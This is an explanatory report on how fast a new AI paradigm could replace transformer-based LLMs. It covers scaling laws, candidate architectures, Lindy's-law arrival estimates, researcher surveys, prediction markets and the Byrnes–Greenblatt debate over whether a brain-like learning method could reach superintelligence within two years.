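# How fast a new AI paradigm could emerge when so much money is concentrated in the field

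## What would count as a new AI paradigm

In artificial intelligence (AI), a paradigm is the basic method that most of the field uses to build systems at a given time. The current one is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and act. Nearly all LLMs use a network design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are all LLMs.

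AI has changed paradigms several times since its modern start in 1956. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) lists symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning as earlier paradigms. Enthusiasts hailed each as a new age, and each produced useful applications before giving way to something that built on it. The shift to deep neural networks is only about fifteen years old. People disagree about how long the next shift would take with so much money and talent now in the field, partly because they mean different things by "new paradigm".

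### How developers build a current model

A neural network passes numbers through many layers of simple units. The connections between units have strengths, called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them until the output is close to what the developer wants. The transformer's distinguishing part is attention. For each token (a word or a piece of one), an attention layer calculates how relevant the other tokens in the passage are and draws information from the relevant ones, so that a pronoun, for example, picks up information from the noun it stands for.

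In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts each next token. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more likely. Such a run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science.

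Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself, and training strengthens whatever led to success. RL works well for mathematics and programming because software can check the answers. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) explains how the Chinese lab DeepSeek used RL to turn its V3 model into R1, which reasons step by step. In Carlini's account, the lab gave V3 a lot of hard problems and, when it got one right, trained it to do more of what it had just done.

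DeepSeek publishes more about its methods than most leading labs, so its V4 model is a convenient example. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. The company then fine-tuned separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other areas, improved each with RL, and trained a single final model to imitate them all. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model from November 2026 that went through much the same sequence.

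### Compute and scaling laws

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per active parameter per token, which puts the pretraining of DeepSeek-V4 at about 10^25 FLOP (6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, citing the Safety Report.

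A scaling law is a fitted curve that says how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow. To get one, researchers train many small models at several compute budgets, find the best result at each budget and draw a curve through those points. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, did this at five budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. For ordinary LLMs they got

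L = 40.95 × C^(−0.0618)

where C is compute in FLOP and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text outside its training data. The exponent is small, which makes progress expensive. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.0618), or about 0.87, so a tenfold increase in spending buys a cut of 13%.

Curves like this have held over a millionfold range of model sizes, and companies plan investments around them, but they are only regularities in past data. The Safety Report warns that they may break down beyond the range anyone has tried, and that a lower loss does not guarantee a more useful product.

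Each method has its own scaling curve. Comparing the curves of an old and a new method gives the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less compute the new method needs to match the old one. Much of the argument over replacements for the transformer is about how large this gain is and whether it grows or shrinks with scale.

### A ladder of change

It helps to sort possible changes by how much of today's recipe they would throw out.

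| What changes | Example | New paradigm? |
|---|---|---|
| A component inside the transformer | Cheaper forms of attention | No |
| A training stage | RL for reasoning | No |
| The network design or training objective | State-space models, text diffusion, world models | Yes, if it displaces the current recipe |
| The learning algorithm | Learning rules modelled on the brain | Yes, on the same condition |
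| The use of neural networks at all | Programs made of explicit symbolic rules | Yes, on the same condition |

Labs often swap components. For V4, DeepSeek replaced the attention of its previous model with two compressed kinds, which keep a shortened record of earlier text. It also changed the connections that carry information between layers and the algorithm that adjusts the weights. On a passage of a million tokens, the new model does 27% of its predecessor's calculation per token and needs 10% of the memory for earlier text. DeepSeek still calls it a transformer.

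Adding a training stage can matter more. Since 2024, developers have used RL to train models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The Safety Report attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from size. DeepSeek-AI call this "a new paradigm of test-time scaling", and the full title of *InfiX-V1* includes the phrase "New Progressive Training Paradigm". If changes like these count as new paradigms, the field gets one every year or two, and the question of speed is mostly settled. But the reasoning models kept the transformer and its pretraining on text, and they still learn by the same algorithm, so a big jump in ability does not have to involve a big change of method.

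The rung for new designs and objectives is where most of the serious candidates sit, and they are at quite different stages.

State-space models read text in order and fold each token into a running summary of fixed size, whereas attention compares every token with every other. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of the field, the computation attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, while that of Mamba, the best-known state-space model, grows only in proportion to it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a model of 550 billion parameters, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, that generates text five times as fast as other leading open models with similar accuracy. But the model mixes Mamba layers with attention layers and then goes through the usual fine-tuning and RL, so it is closer to a major change to one part of the transformer than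 to a replacement for it. A model that beat the transformer without using any attention would be a stronger candidate for a new paradigm.

Text diffusion models start from a passage of blanks and fill in many of them at once over several passes, whereas an ordinary LLM writes one token after another. This can make them faster. Wang and colleagues cite open models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary ones, and commercial systems reported to be up to ten times as fast. But diffusion models take more compute to train. A widely quoted estimate was that they need 16 times as much as an ordinary LLM for the same quality of prediction. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to check it and got 12.8 times for the basic version. When they had the model fill in text block by block, and divided the network into one part for finished text and another for blanks, the figure fell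 to 7.8 with blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 with blocks of four. Some of that improvement comes from making the model more like an ordinary LLM, which is what a diffusion model with blocks of one token would be. The networks in these experiments are also transformers, so the differences are in the training objective and the way they generate text.

World models predict how an environment will change when someone acts in it, which lets a system try out plans before carrying them out. One popular version is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), championed by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. As *LeWorldModel* (2026) explains, a JEPA compresses what it observes into a short list of numbers and predicts the next list rather than every pixel. The model in that paper controls simulated objects and has 15 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V4.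 Data is a large part of the problem, because text is plentiful and needs no labels, while a world model that learns from actions needs records of a situation, an action and its result. Some startups pay people to film their cooking and laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads, the news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

All of this normally still relies on backpropagation, the algorithm that measures the error at a network's output and sends corrections back through every layer. A new learning algorithm would replace that too. In predictive coding, a theory of how the brain learns, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and adjusts itself using its own local errors. According to *Local learning is all you need* (2026), models based on this principle have "consistently failed to match" the best deep networks.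 The paper's own network is clearly better at classification than earlier networks of this kind, and its internal activity resembles that of the human visual system at least as closely as established vision models do. This is progress in computational neuroscience, but the network is still far from rivaling an LLM.

The largest departure from current AI would be a system with no neural network. In the 1970s, AI researchers built a program that diagnosed bacterial infections using hundreds of if-then rules they got from doctors. Hardly anyone proposes going back to that. Newer symbolic projects tend to be hybrids. The startup Ndea, for example, plans to use deep learning to guide a search for programs that solve a task, according to The Decoder. Jensen and colleagues include this kind of combination among their six candidates for the next paradigm. They also include teams of cooperating AI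 agents, but developers can build such teams out of LLMs without changing how the underlying models work.

In this report, a new AI paradigm is a change at least as large as the transformer that also replaces the current method. The transformer was a new network design that kept neural networks and backpropagation, so the smallest change that can qualify is a new design or training objective. Adding a layer or a helper program to the current method does not qualify. Scott Alexander draws a similar distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* by asking how recent a common ancestor LLMs and their successor would share.

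A reasonable objection is that the rungs have no clear boundaries between them. *From Tokens to States* (2026) treats an LLM as a world model under five restrictions (for instance, it handles only discrete tokens and has no stored memory of the state of the world) and describes a continuous path that relaxes them. If the field relaxed the restrictions one at a time, nobody could name the year the paradigm changed. The ladder works best for a successor that arrives as a recognisable alternative, which is also the case most forecasts are about.

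### Discovery, demonstration and maturity

Measuring how quickly a paradigm emerges also requires an end point. A method is discovered when someone first states it, demonstrated when it first clearly beats the established method at something that matters, and mature when it is in general use at the largest scale. ChatGPT was released five years after the transformer was published. Text diffusion shows how long a method can remain between discovery and maturity. The work that Wang and colleagues build on dates back to 2021. By October 2026, there was a good case that diffusion generated text faster than the established method, but it still cost more to train, and Wang and colleagues still called it an alternative.

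Discovery depends on ideas and on people with the freedom to pursue them. Money can pay for more such people, but nobody can plan when they will have an insight. Jensen and colleagues point out that the successor to a dominant paradigm is often obvious only in retrospect, so the next one may already have been discovered and published.

Showing that a new method is better requires experiments and some agreement on what counts as better. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of alternative methods for writing code, found that researchers test each family of models on different tasks with different measures, making them hard to compare directly. The way a model is scored can also distort a comparison. When Wang and colleagues scored the same trained diffusion models in two ways, they got a compute disadvantage of 17.8 times with the older method and 12.8 times with the newer one,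 so part of the apparent gap came from the scoring. Their main comparison also used 10^20 FLOP, a millionth of what the largest training runs use, and the result may not hold at larger scales.

Money helps most directly at the maturity stage, where it buys chips, data and engineers to rewrite software tuned for transformers. The new method also has to catch up with LLMs while the labs keep improving them. A forecast of "five years" could therefore refer to three very different things: a paper, a convincing experiment or a widely used product.

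### The dispute over money and ideas

Whether AI needs a successor to the LLM is a separate, open question. Carlini compares the argument that LLMs will hit a limit to the claim that nobody will reach the moon by building taller towers. Physics explains why towers fail, but no comparable law sets a limit for LLMs, and they have already done several things that sceptics said they could not. Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%.

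People who expect a successor disagree about what is delaying it. Alexander thinks a good new method would mature fast, because the labs already have the computers that the transformer had to wait for. Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, worries that the same concentration of money holds back alternatives. VentureBeat reported him telling a conference that pressure from investors has narrowed research to a single design, although some of those investors have lately put a billion dollars or more into individual labs with other plans. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, doubts that money matters much either way, because he thinks the missing piece is an idea about how brains learn, which a researcher with a toy model might find.

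How fast a new paradigm could emerge affects AI timelines, because anyone who thinks LLMs will fall short of human ability has to add the time it would take to replace them. It also affects whether safety work and rules built around LLMs would still apply. A system that learned from its own experience would not pick up roughly human values from human writing, as LLMs seem to, and regulators who watch giant data centres could miss a method that needed very little compute.

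## Estimating the wait from past breakthroughs and expert opinion

The simplest way to guess when the next paradigm will arrive is to look at how long ago the last one arrived. Scott Alexander does this in the 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay. He is answering people who think LLMs can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, and who conclude that AGI is too far off to worry about. He replies that this conclusion doesn't follow, even if they are right about LLMs.

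Alexander starts from a list of landmarks: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the LLM in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The wait depends on how far back in this list the successor has to branch off. In Alexander's reading, Yann LeCun would keep deep learning but drop LLMs, so he needs a change about as big as the transformer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, wants to combine deep learning with something else, which may be a bigger job.

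The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so he expects to wait about nine more years for something equally revolutionary, and sixteen for something on the scale of deep learning. These are middle estimates. He gives a 25% chance of a transformer-scale change within three years and of a deep-learning-scale change within five, which is roughly when people who believe in LLMs expect AGI anyway.

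Alexander expects the new method to mature fast because most of the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT went into scaling up, which the labs have now done. He doesn't expect them to risk much on alternatives while LLMs keep improving with scale. He predicts that if LLMs stalled, there would be "a few months of confusion" while the labs tried proposals they already had, and then progress would resume where it left off.

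This last part doesn't fit well with the nine-year estimate. If the proposals already exist, the timing of a demonstration would depend on when LLMs stall and have little to do with the number of years since 2017. The "few months" estimate also assumes that at least one of the proposals works.

### The arithmetic of the estimate

Alexander's rule of thumb is Lindy's Law, which holds that a process nobody understands will, on average, go on for about as long as it already has. He explains the reasoning in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with a geyser. If a sign says it last erupted 100,000 years ago, you would be very lucky to see it erupt in the next hour, but an eruption within the hour is quite likely if the sign says ten minutes ago.

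Suppose the whole wait between two breakthroughs is W years, of which T have passed. If we know nothing else, today is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait, so the elapsed fraction T/W is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The breakthrough comes within the next t years if W is at most T + t, which is the same as saying that T/W is at least T/(T + t). The chance of that is

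P(arrival within t years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

This equals one half when t = T and one quarter when t = T/3. With T = 9, the median is nine years and the 25% point is three. With T = 16, the median is 16 years and the 25% point is 5.3, which Alexander rounds to five. In the geyser essay, he dates the current era of scaling to 2019 and gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years, which matches the formula's result of 2/(7 + 2).

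Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive the same formula differently. Laplace's rule of succession, a much older forecasting rule, gives different answers depending on how you divide time into trials. After ten years without an earthquake, it puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3 if you count the decade as one trial, and at 11/21 if you count ten yearly trials. To fix this, they assume that events arrive at random at a constant but unknown average rate, and start from a prior on that rate that doesn't depend on the unit of time. For a single past event T years ago, the chance of another within the next t years is then t/(T + t).

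The formula has a very long tail, with a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized change takes more than 27 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81. Alexander quotes only the early end, which is fair when answering people who dismiss AGI as remote, but anyone who wanted to dismiss it could quote the late end.

### Counting research effort instead of years

Alexander regards the Lindy figures as an upper bound on the wait because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. We can quantify this by measuring research effort instead of years. If E is all the research effort since 2017, the chance that the breakthrough comes within the next e units of effort is e/(E + e). The median wait is then the time it takes total effort to double, and there is a 25% chance that the breakthrough comes by the time the total has grown by a third.

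Take growth of 30% a year, purely as an illustration. Annual effort is then 1.3^9, or about 10.6, times what it was in 2017, and the field gets through work much faster than it used to. The wait is

t = ln(1 + k(1 − 1.3^(−9))) / ln(1.3)

with k = 1 for the median and k = 1/3 for the 25% point. The median falls from nine years to about 2.5, and the 25% point from three years to about one.

| Effort on alternatives | 25% point | Median |
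|---|---|---|
| Grows 30% a year, from 2017 onwards | 1.0 years | 2.5 years |
| Grows 10% a year, from 2017 onwards | 1.8 years | 4.8 years |
| Stays flat | 3 years | 9 years |
| Flat until now, then halves | 6 years | 18 years |

When work in the field grows fast, the estimated wait depends almost entirely on the growth rate and very little on the date of the last breakthrough. Counting from deep learning in 2010 instead of the transformer in 2017 moves the median wait from 2.5 years to 2.6, because most of the work is recent either way.

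But the growth rate should count only effort that could lead to a new paradigm. A researcher who spends the year cleaning data for the next LLM adds to the size of the field but probably not to the search for a successor to LLMs. If the number of people looking for alternatives has stayed flat while the field has grown rapidly, the median is still nine years. If Llion Jones is right that research is narrowing, we are in one of the lower rows. Alexander's view that labs won't pursue alternatives while LLMs are improving also implies a lower row, although his claim that a new paradigm will arrive sooner than under Lindy's Law requires an upper one. The right row could be in between, since people working on LLMs might stumble on a successor.

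The calculation also treats a year of one person's work as equally valuable whenever it happens, but economists have measured ideas getting harder to find in several fields. Suppose that each new attempt at a breakthrough requires adding 1% to the total effort so far. If that total grows by 30% a year, the field makes about 26 attempts every year. We are then back to counting calendar years, and the median wait is again nine years. Alexander himself thinks that growing numbers of researchers and harder problems usually cancel out, leaving the time between advances about constant. He expects AI to be an exception because the field has added researchers at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon add their own work.

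### How little one interval can tell

These estimates all start from the nine years since 2017, and one breakthrough followed by a wait tells us almost nothing about how often breakthroughs happen. Sevilla and Erdil's method gives a usable answer for a single event only after they add a "virtual success", an imaginary extra event that rules out extremely low rates. They warn that this makes the rule predict the next event too soon when the observation period is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. For example, one day after Google's researchers published the transformer, the formula would have given an even chance of an equally large breakthrough within another day.

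Counting more events should improve the estimate. If S events happened in a period of T years that begins with the first of them, Sevilla and Erdil's general formula puts the chance of no event in the next t years at (1 + t/T)^(−S). Deep learning was at least as big a change as the transformer, so it is reasonable to count both, which makes two events in sixteen years. The median wait is then 6.6 years and the 25% point is 2.5. But if we leave out the virtual success, as they do in one of their worked examples, the median rises to 16 years. The data are so thin that this one imaginary event changes the median by more than nine years.

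The estimate also depends on which landmarks are counted. Jensen and colleagues list four paradigms since 1956, including deep neural networks. Four events in seventy years give a median wait of 13 years and a 25% chance of a new paradigm within about five. Alexander's list mostly covers advances in the approach that prevailed, and even so it has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010. A forecaster using the rule in 1990 would have expected to wait another 23 years, close to the actual 20. In 1977, the same rule would have predicted a wait of ten years, which was too short by more than two decades.

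Hindsight also creates a problem in the other direction. The transformer is on the list because it later succeeded. If somebody published an equally important idea in 2023, it wouldn't be on anyone's list yet, so nine years is only the time since the last discovery that people have recognised. The entries also mark different stages of development. The 1967 entry is an early network, while the 2010 entry marks when networks with many layers, by then an old idea, began to take over.

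AGI may not need exactly one more advance on the scale of the transformer. It may need only a smaller one, such as the use of reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which didn't replace the existing recipe. It may also need two big advances. Under the same assumptions, the chance of two within t years is the square of the chance of one, so it is 25% within nine years and about 6% within three.

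### Starting with a more realistic expectation

The odd result about the day after publication comes from assuming we know nothing, when we do know that ambitious research usually takes a while. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, shows how to include this knowledge in an estimate. He asks what someone should have believed in 2021 about when AGI itself would arrive, if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had yet succeeded.

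Davidson first tries Laplace's rule, counting each year since 1956 as a failed trial. This gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it implies that the founders of the field should have given themselves a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd. He therefore replaces the 50% with a lower "first-trial probability", based on how long comparable projects take. One of his comparisons is a list of eleven major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years to complete. He settles on 1 in 300, but calls all the arguments behind the number "fairly weak".

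In the simplest version of his model, if the first-trial probability is 1/N and n years have already failed, the chance of success within t more years is

t/(N − 1 + n + t)

This is Alexander's formula with N − 1 years added to the time already waited. Laplace's rule uses N = 2, which gives a chance of 16/81, or 20%, for the sixteen years to 2036. With N = 300, the chance is 16/379, or 4%.

Davidson then changes what counts as a trial. Counting percentage increases in total researcher-years instead of calendar years doubles his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting growth in the compute used to develop AI systems raises it to 15%. Both inputs were growing fast, so the following years would contain unusually many trials. His overall estimate was about 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. The lesson about starting assumptions still holds, but the percentages are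 of little use now because the framework deliberately leaves out how close AI has come to the goal, and that has changed enormously since 2021.

It makes a big difference when applied to paradigms. Someone in 2017 might have given the next transformer-sized change a 1 in 15 chance of arriving in the first year, which implies a median wait of 14 years. That doesn't seem too pessimistic, given the history. After nine years without such a change, their median would be another 23 years, and their 25% point would be nearly eight years away instead of three. Effort-based counting would lower these figures again, by an amount that depends on which row of the table you believe.

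Simple arrival-rate arguments can support a median wait of anywhere from about two and a half years to more than twenty, even when the arithmetic is correct. They show that a new paradigm within five years is a realistic possibility, but they can't show much more unless we know how much real effort is going into alternatives.

### What researchers say

The best-known survey on whether the current approach is enough to reach AGI comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. As part of a study of the field's future, it asked its community how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Fortune (2025) contrasted this result with the views of company leaders. OpenAI's Sam Altman had written that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had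 said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026.

According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part. Two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could skip topics. Only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body, and just over 55% answered those on reasoning, so the 76% may be based on the answers of far fewer than 475 people.

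The respondents also seem to have favored older methods. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Employees of frontier labs would probably have answered very differently, but the labs have their own reasons for optimism. Fortune points out that forecasts like Altman's and Amodei's help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. In addition, AAAI's panel did its work between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so the survey's respondents were judging models that are now several generations out of date.

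Even at face value, the answers don't show how soon respondents expect a better method. A researcher who expects one next year and another who expects one in 2070 could both tick "very unlikely". It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were new at the time, and some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning as part of scaling up while others considered it a new approach.

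Doubts about the transformer extend beyond academia. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Altman telling a room of students that he bets there is another architecture to find that would be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs" (long short-term memory networks, an older design that reads text in order). The essay supports his view by arguing that several of the transformer's worst inefficiencies are mathematical lower bounds that better engineering can't remove. That is a reason to keep looking, but Altman didn't say when he expects the new architecture to be found.

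People who expect a successor don't agree on what it will be, either. Jensen and colleagues held roundtables with senior AI researchers in February and March 2025, and their six candidates range from brain-like chips to quantum computing. They chose these as possible directions, without claiming that any was likely.

### A bet that is about to fall due

Two machine learning researchers, Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle, have a public bet on whether "a Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle is betting that it will, against Rush, whom the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode* introduces as a professor at Cornell Tech and a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a page on a play-money prediction market, reproduces the terms.

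With less than four weeks to go, Frankle is in a very strong position because the leading language models are still transformers or close relatives. The phrase "Transformer-like" leaves the most room for argument. One trader asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, and reported that these count as transformers as long as the experts do. Hybrids that mix attention with state-space layers are harder to classify. Even if hybrids counted against Frankle, he would lose only if they led on most language benchmarks. Matching other models at higher speed, as NVIDIA's Nemotron does, wouldn't be enough.

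The forecasts differ surprisingly widely. The chance that the proposition holds is 64% on Manifold, but 98% on a nearly identical question with 19 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024). The higher figure looks much more accurate. One Manifold trader stopped betting against transformers because they had come to think that researchers would mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. Such a shift would directly affect the effort calculation.

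Similar markets have also favoured the transformer. Manifold's *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer* had an end-of-2024 deadline and resolved to "no". A "yes" required several of the best models to have adopted a method with no attention layers and better scaling laws. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* gives a 16% chance, but only five people have traded on it, so the estimate is very weak evidence.

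A win for Frankle would be only weak evidence against the arrival formula. Applied in mid-2022, five years after the transformer, the formula gives a 4.5/9.5, or 47%, chance of an equally large discovery by January 2027. Rush also needs more than a discovery to win the bet. If someone had found the transformer's successor in 2025 but was still testing it on small models, transformers would hold nearly all the benchmark records on New Year's Day 2027 and Rush would lose.

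## The argument that a brain-like method could mature within two years

Past breakthroughs give only a loose estimate of when the next method will arrive, because they don't show what that method will be. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI at the Astera Institute, considers one possible successor, an algorithm that learns the way the human brain does. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, he argues that once such an algorithm does anything impressive, superintelligence will follow within two years. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He hopes researchers keep failing to find the algorithm, because nobody yet knows how to make the result safe.

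### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes's argument starts from the view that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, is more or less one learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing and is repeated across about 100 million similar units. Nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories, and the simulations based on them have no practical use. But people use their cortex to start companies and invent sciences, and nobody has to redesign their brains for each new job. A correct and complete theory of the cortex would, in principle, let programmers build a machine that could do the same.

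Byrnes thinks the brain's algorithm must be fairly simple. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change the design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. He is looking for what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which he believes LLMs lack and will never have.

The brain proves that some physical system can learn this way, but not that people can work out the algorithm soon or that it would run well on our chips. Byrnes guesses that a single consumer gaming graphics card could run the algorithm at human level and speed, and could even train it from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that went into LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10^22, or one five-hundredth of the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4. Ten of NVIDIA's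 H100 data-centre chips, at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second each, would take 23 days at full speed, which is close to his guess of "a couple weeks".

These numbers come from his opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend them in the post. A commenter estimated that a human lifetime takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computation, fifteen times his figure, and that training with that much would cost about $200,000 in 2025. Thousands of organisations could afford that, so this part of the argument would still hold if his estimate were too low by a factor of ten, though not by a factor of ten thousand.

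### From "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence

Byrnes expects the new method to need between 0 and 30 person-years of research to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which LLMs become superintelligent, where crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years. He thinks the new method would take two years at most to cross it, and he wouldn't rule out zero, because a single training run might take the system past both points in the same week.

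Byrnes counts the two years to maturity from when a method stops being "seemingly irrelevant". By that phrase he means something like the present state of probabilistic programming, a way of writing statistical models as computer programs. It beats a few benchmarks and has some niche uses and keen supporters, but almost everyone else ignores it. A method leaves this state when it does valuable intellectual work that LLMs can't, or when many people come to believe that it leads to AGI. He thinks most of the work will come before that point. His estimate for the arrival of the paradigm as a whole is "probably 5 to 25 years", which from mid-2025 means 2030 to 2050, though he adds that nobody knows.

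He thinks the last stretch is short because of how the method would learn. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text, which produces a lot of progress quickly but stops helping at around the level of existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they developed a new sign language, whereas an LLM trained on no grammatical text would not start producing any.

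Byrnes compares such a system to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without copying human games. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far beyond any human takes very little, because human ability isn't a natural stopping point for a system that doesn't imitate humans. Developers would also have obvious ways to improve a program with human ability, such as making it bigger, running it faster, or making a million copies that share what they learn.

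Byrnes then challenges anyone who expects a slower transition to name the bottleneck. It can't be a missing ingredient that is easy to add. It would have to let the method do impressive things yet keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of anything that would. If researchers did get stuck, they could turn to what he calls a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 detailed papers about the brain, which should become much easier to use once somebody understands the broad outline.

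This is why Byrnes doubts that money matters much. In his view, researchers with toy models set the pace, and he expects them to struggle for funding until their method does something LLMs can't. After that, he thinks, they will need so little compute that they can do without investors. Once the method is known, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence.

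Money may still affect the pace of discovery. If progress depends on a few people with unusual ideas, salaries that draw them into LLM work will slow the search, and grants that let them continue their own research will speed it up. But Byrnes also points out that decades of work and billions of dollars have not yet explained the cortex, which suggests that even large sums produce little of this kind of insight.

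### Why nobody has found it yet

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long argued that technology develops more smoothly than this. He reasons that if a much better way of building AI existed, it would be worth a fortune, so some of the many people looking for it would already have found at least a poor version.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in valuable technologies are rare, but he lists a few inventions that could have come much earlier: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These are weak comparisons, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year trying to invent them. His example of the nuclear chain reaction is better. Nobody could have produced one before physicists understood the nucleus, however much money was available, and Byrnes suggests that a similar gap in understanding could be holding up AI.

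His other comparison was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that carried a million-dollar prize and was still unproved when he wrote. His explanation for why nobody had solved it was "I guess it's hard." He wrote that somebody might have solved it if companies had spent billions of dollars on it, but not necessarily. He added that the proof could be hard to find without being complicated, because many proofs look elegant once found.

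Christiano's views also give Byrnes some support. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Byrnes quotes Christiano's 2018 claim that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, data and ordinary software of 2017, could plausibly get close to the state of the art in machine learning within three years. That is 60 person-years, only twice Byrnes's upper figure. They disagree more about whether a far better method remains to be found than about how long it takes to perfect a known one.

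### Whether weak versions would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the most detailed case against the two-year figure in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects researchers to build an inefficient version of the new method long before they build a good one. They would run it on a huge cluster and probably combine it with LLMs, so its benefits would arrive gradually. He expects somebody to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and to do so more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

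He doesn't think a simple core implies quick development, either. He writes that most of what matters in a modern LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, yet LLMs still took many years of research to develop.

Greenblatt also interprets the history of Go differently. Programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability in chess and Go, and some of the earlier ones played quite well with the help of human games and rules of thumb. Even AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, took from hour 15 to hour 40 of one training run to go from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times more compute.

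He answers the challenge about bottlenecks by pointing to efficiency. The first version to match top experts might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a lot of algorithmic research. Near the top of the human range, Greenblatt expects each tenfold increase in compute to raise performance by about 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's abilities are spread). He defines strongly superhuman play in Go as three standard deviations above the best human. By these estimates, going from the best human level to strongly superhuman would take 10^(3/1.2), or about 300, times more compute, which is less than the thousandfold gap.

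| | Compute to match top humans (FLOP) | Compute to be strongly superhuman (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's starting point | 2 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Greenblatt's starting point | 3 × 10^26 | 10^29 |

The lower row uses the estimate of 3 × 10^23 FLOP for a human lifetime. With Byrnes's starting point, the whole climb takes less compute than DeepSeek used to pretrain V4, and many companies could pay for it now. With Greenblatt's, the climb starts at about the compute of the largest LLM training runs and ends at hundreds of times that amount. In that case, the method would stay near human level until somebody built far larger data centres or found a much more efficient version, and the firms with the most money would have a large advantage. Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth, because the first version hasn't been built.

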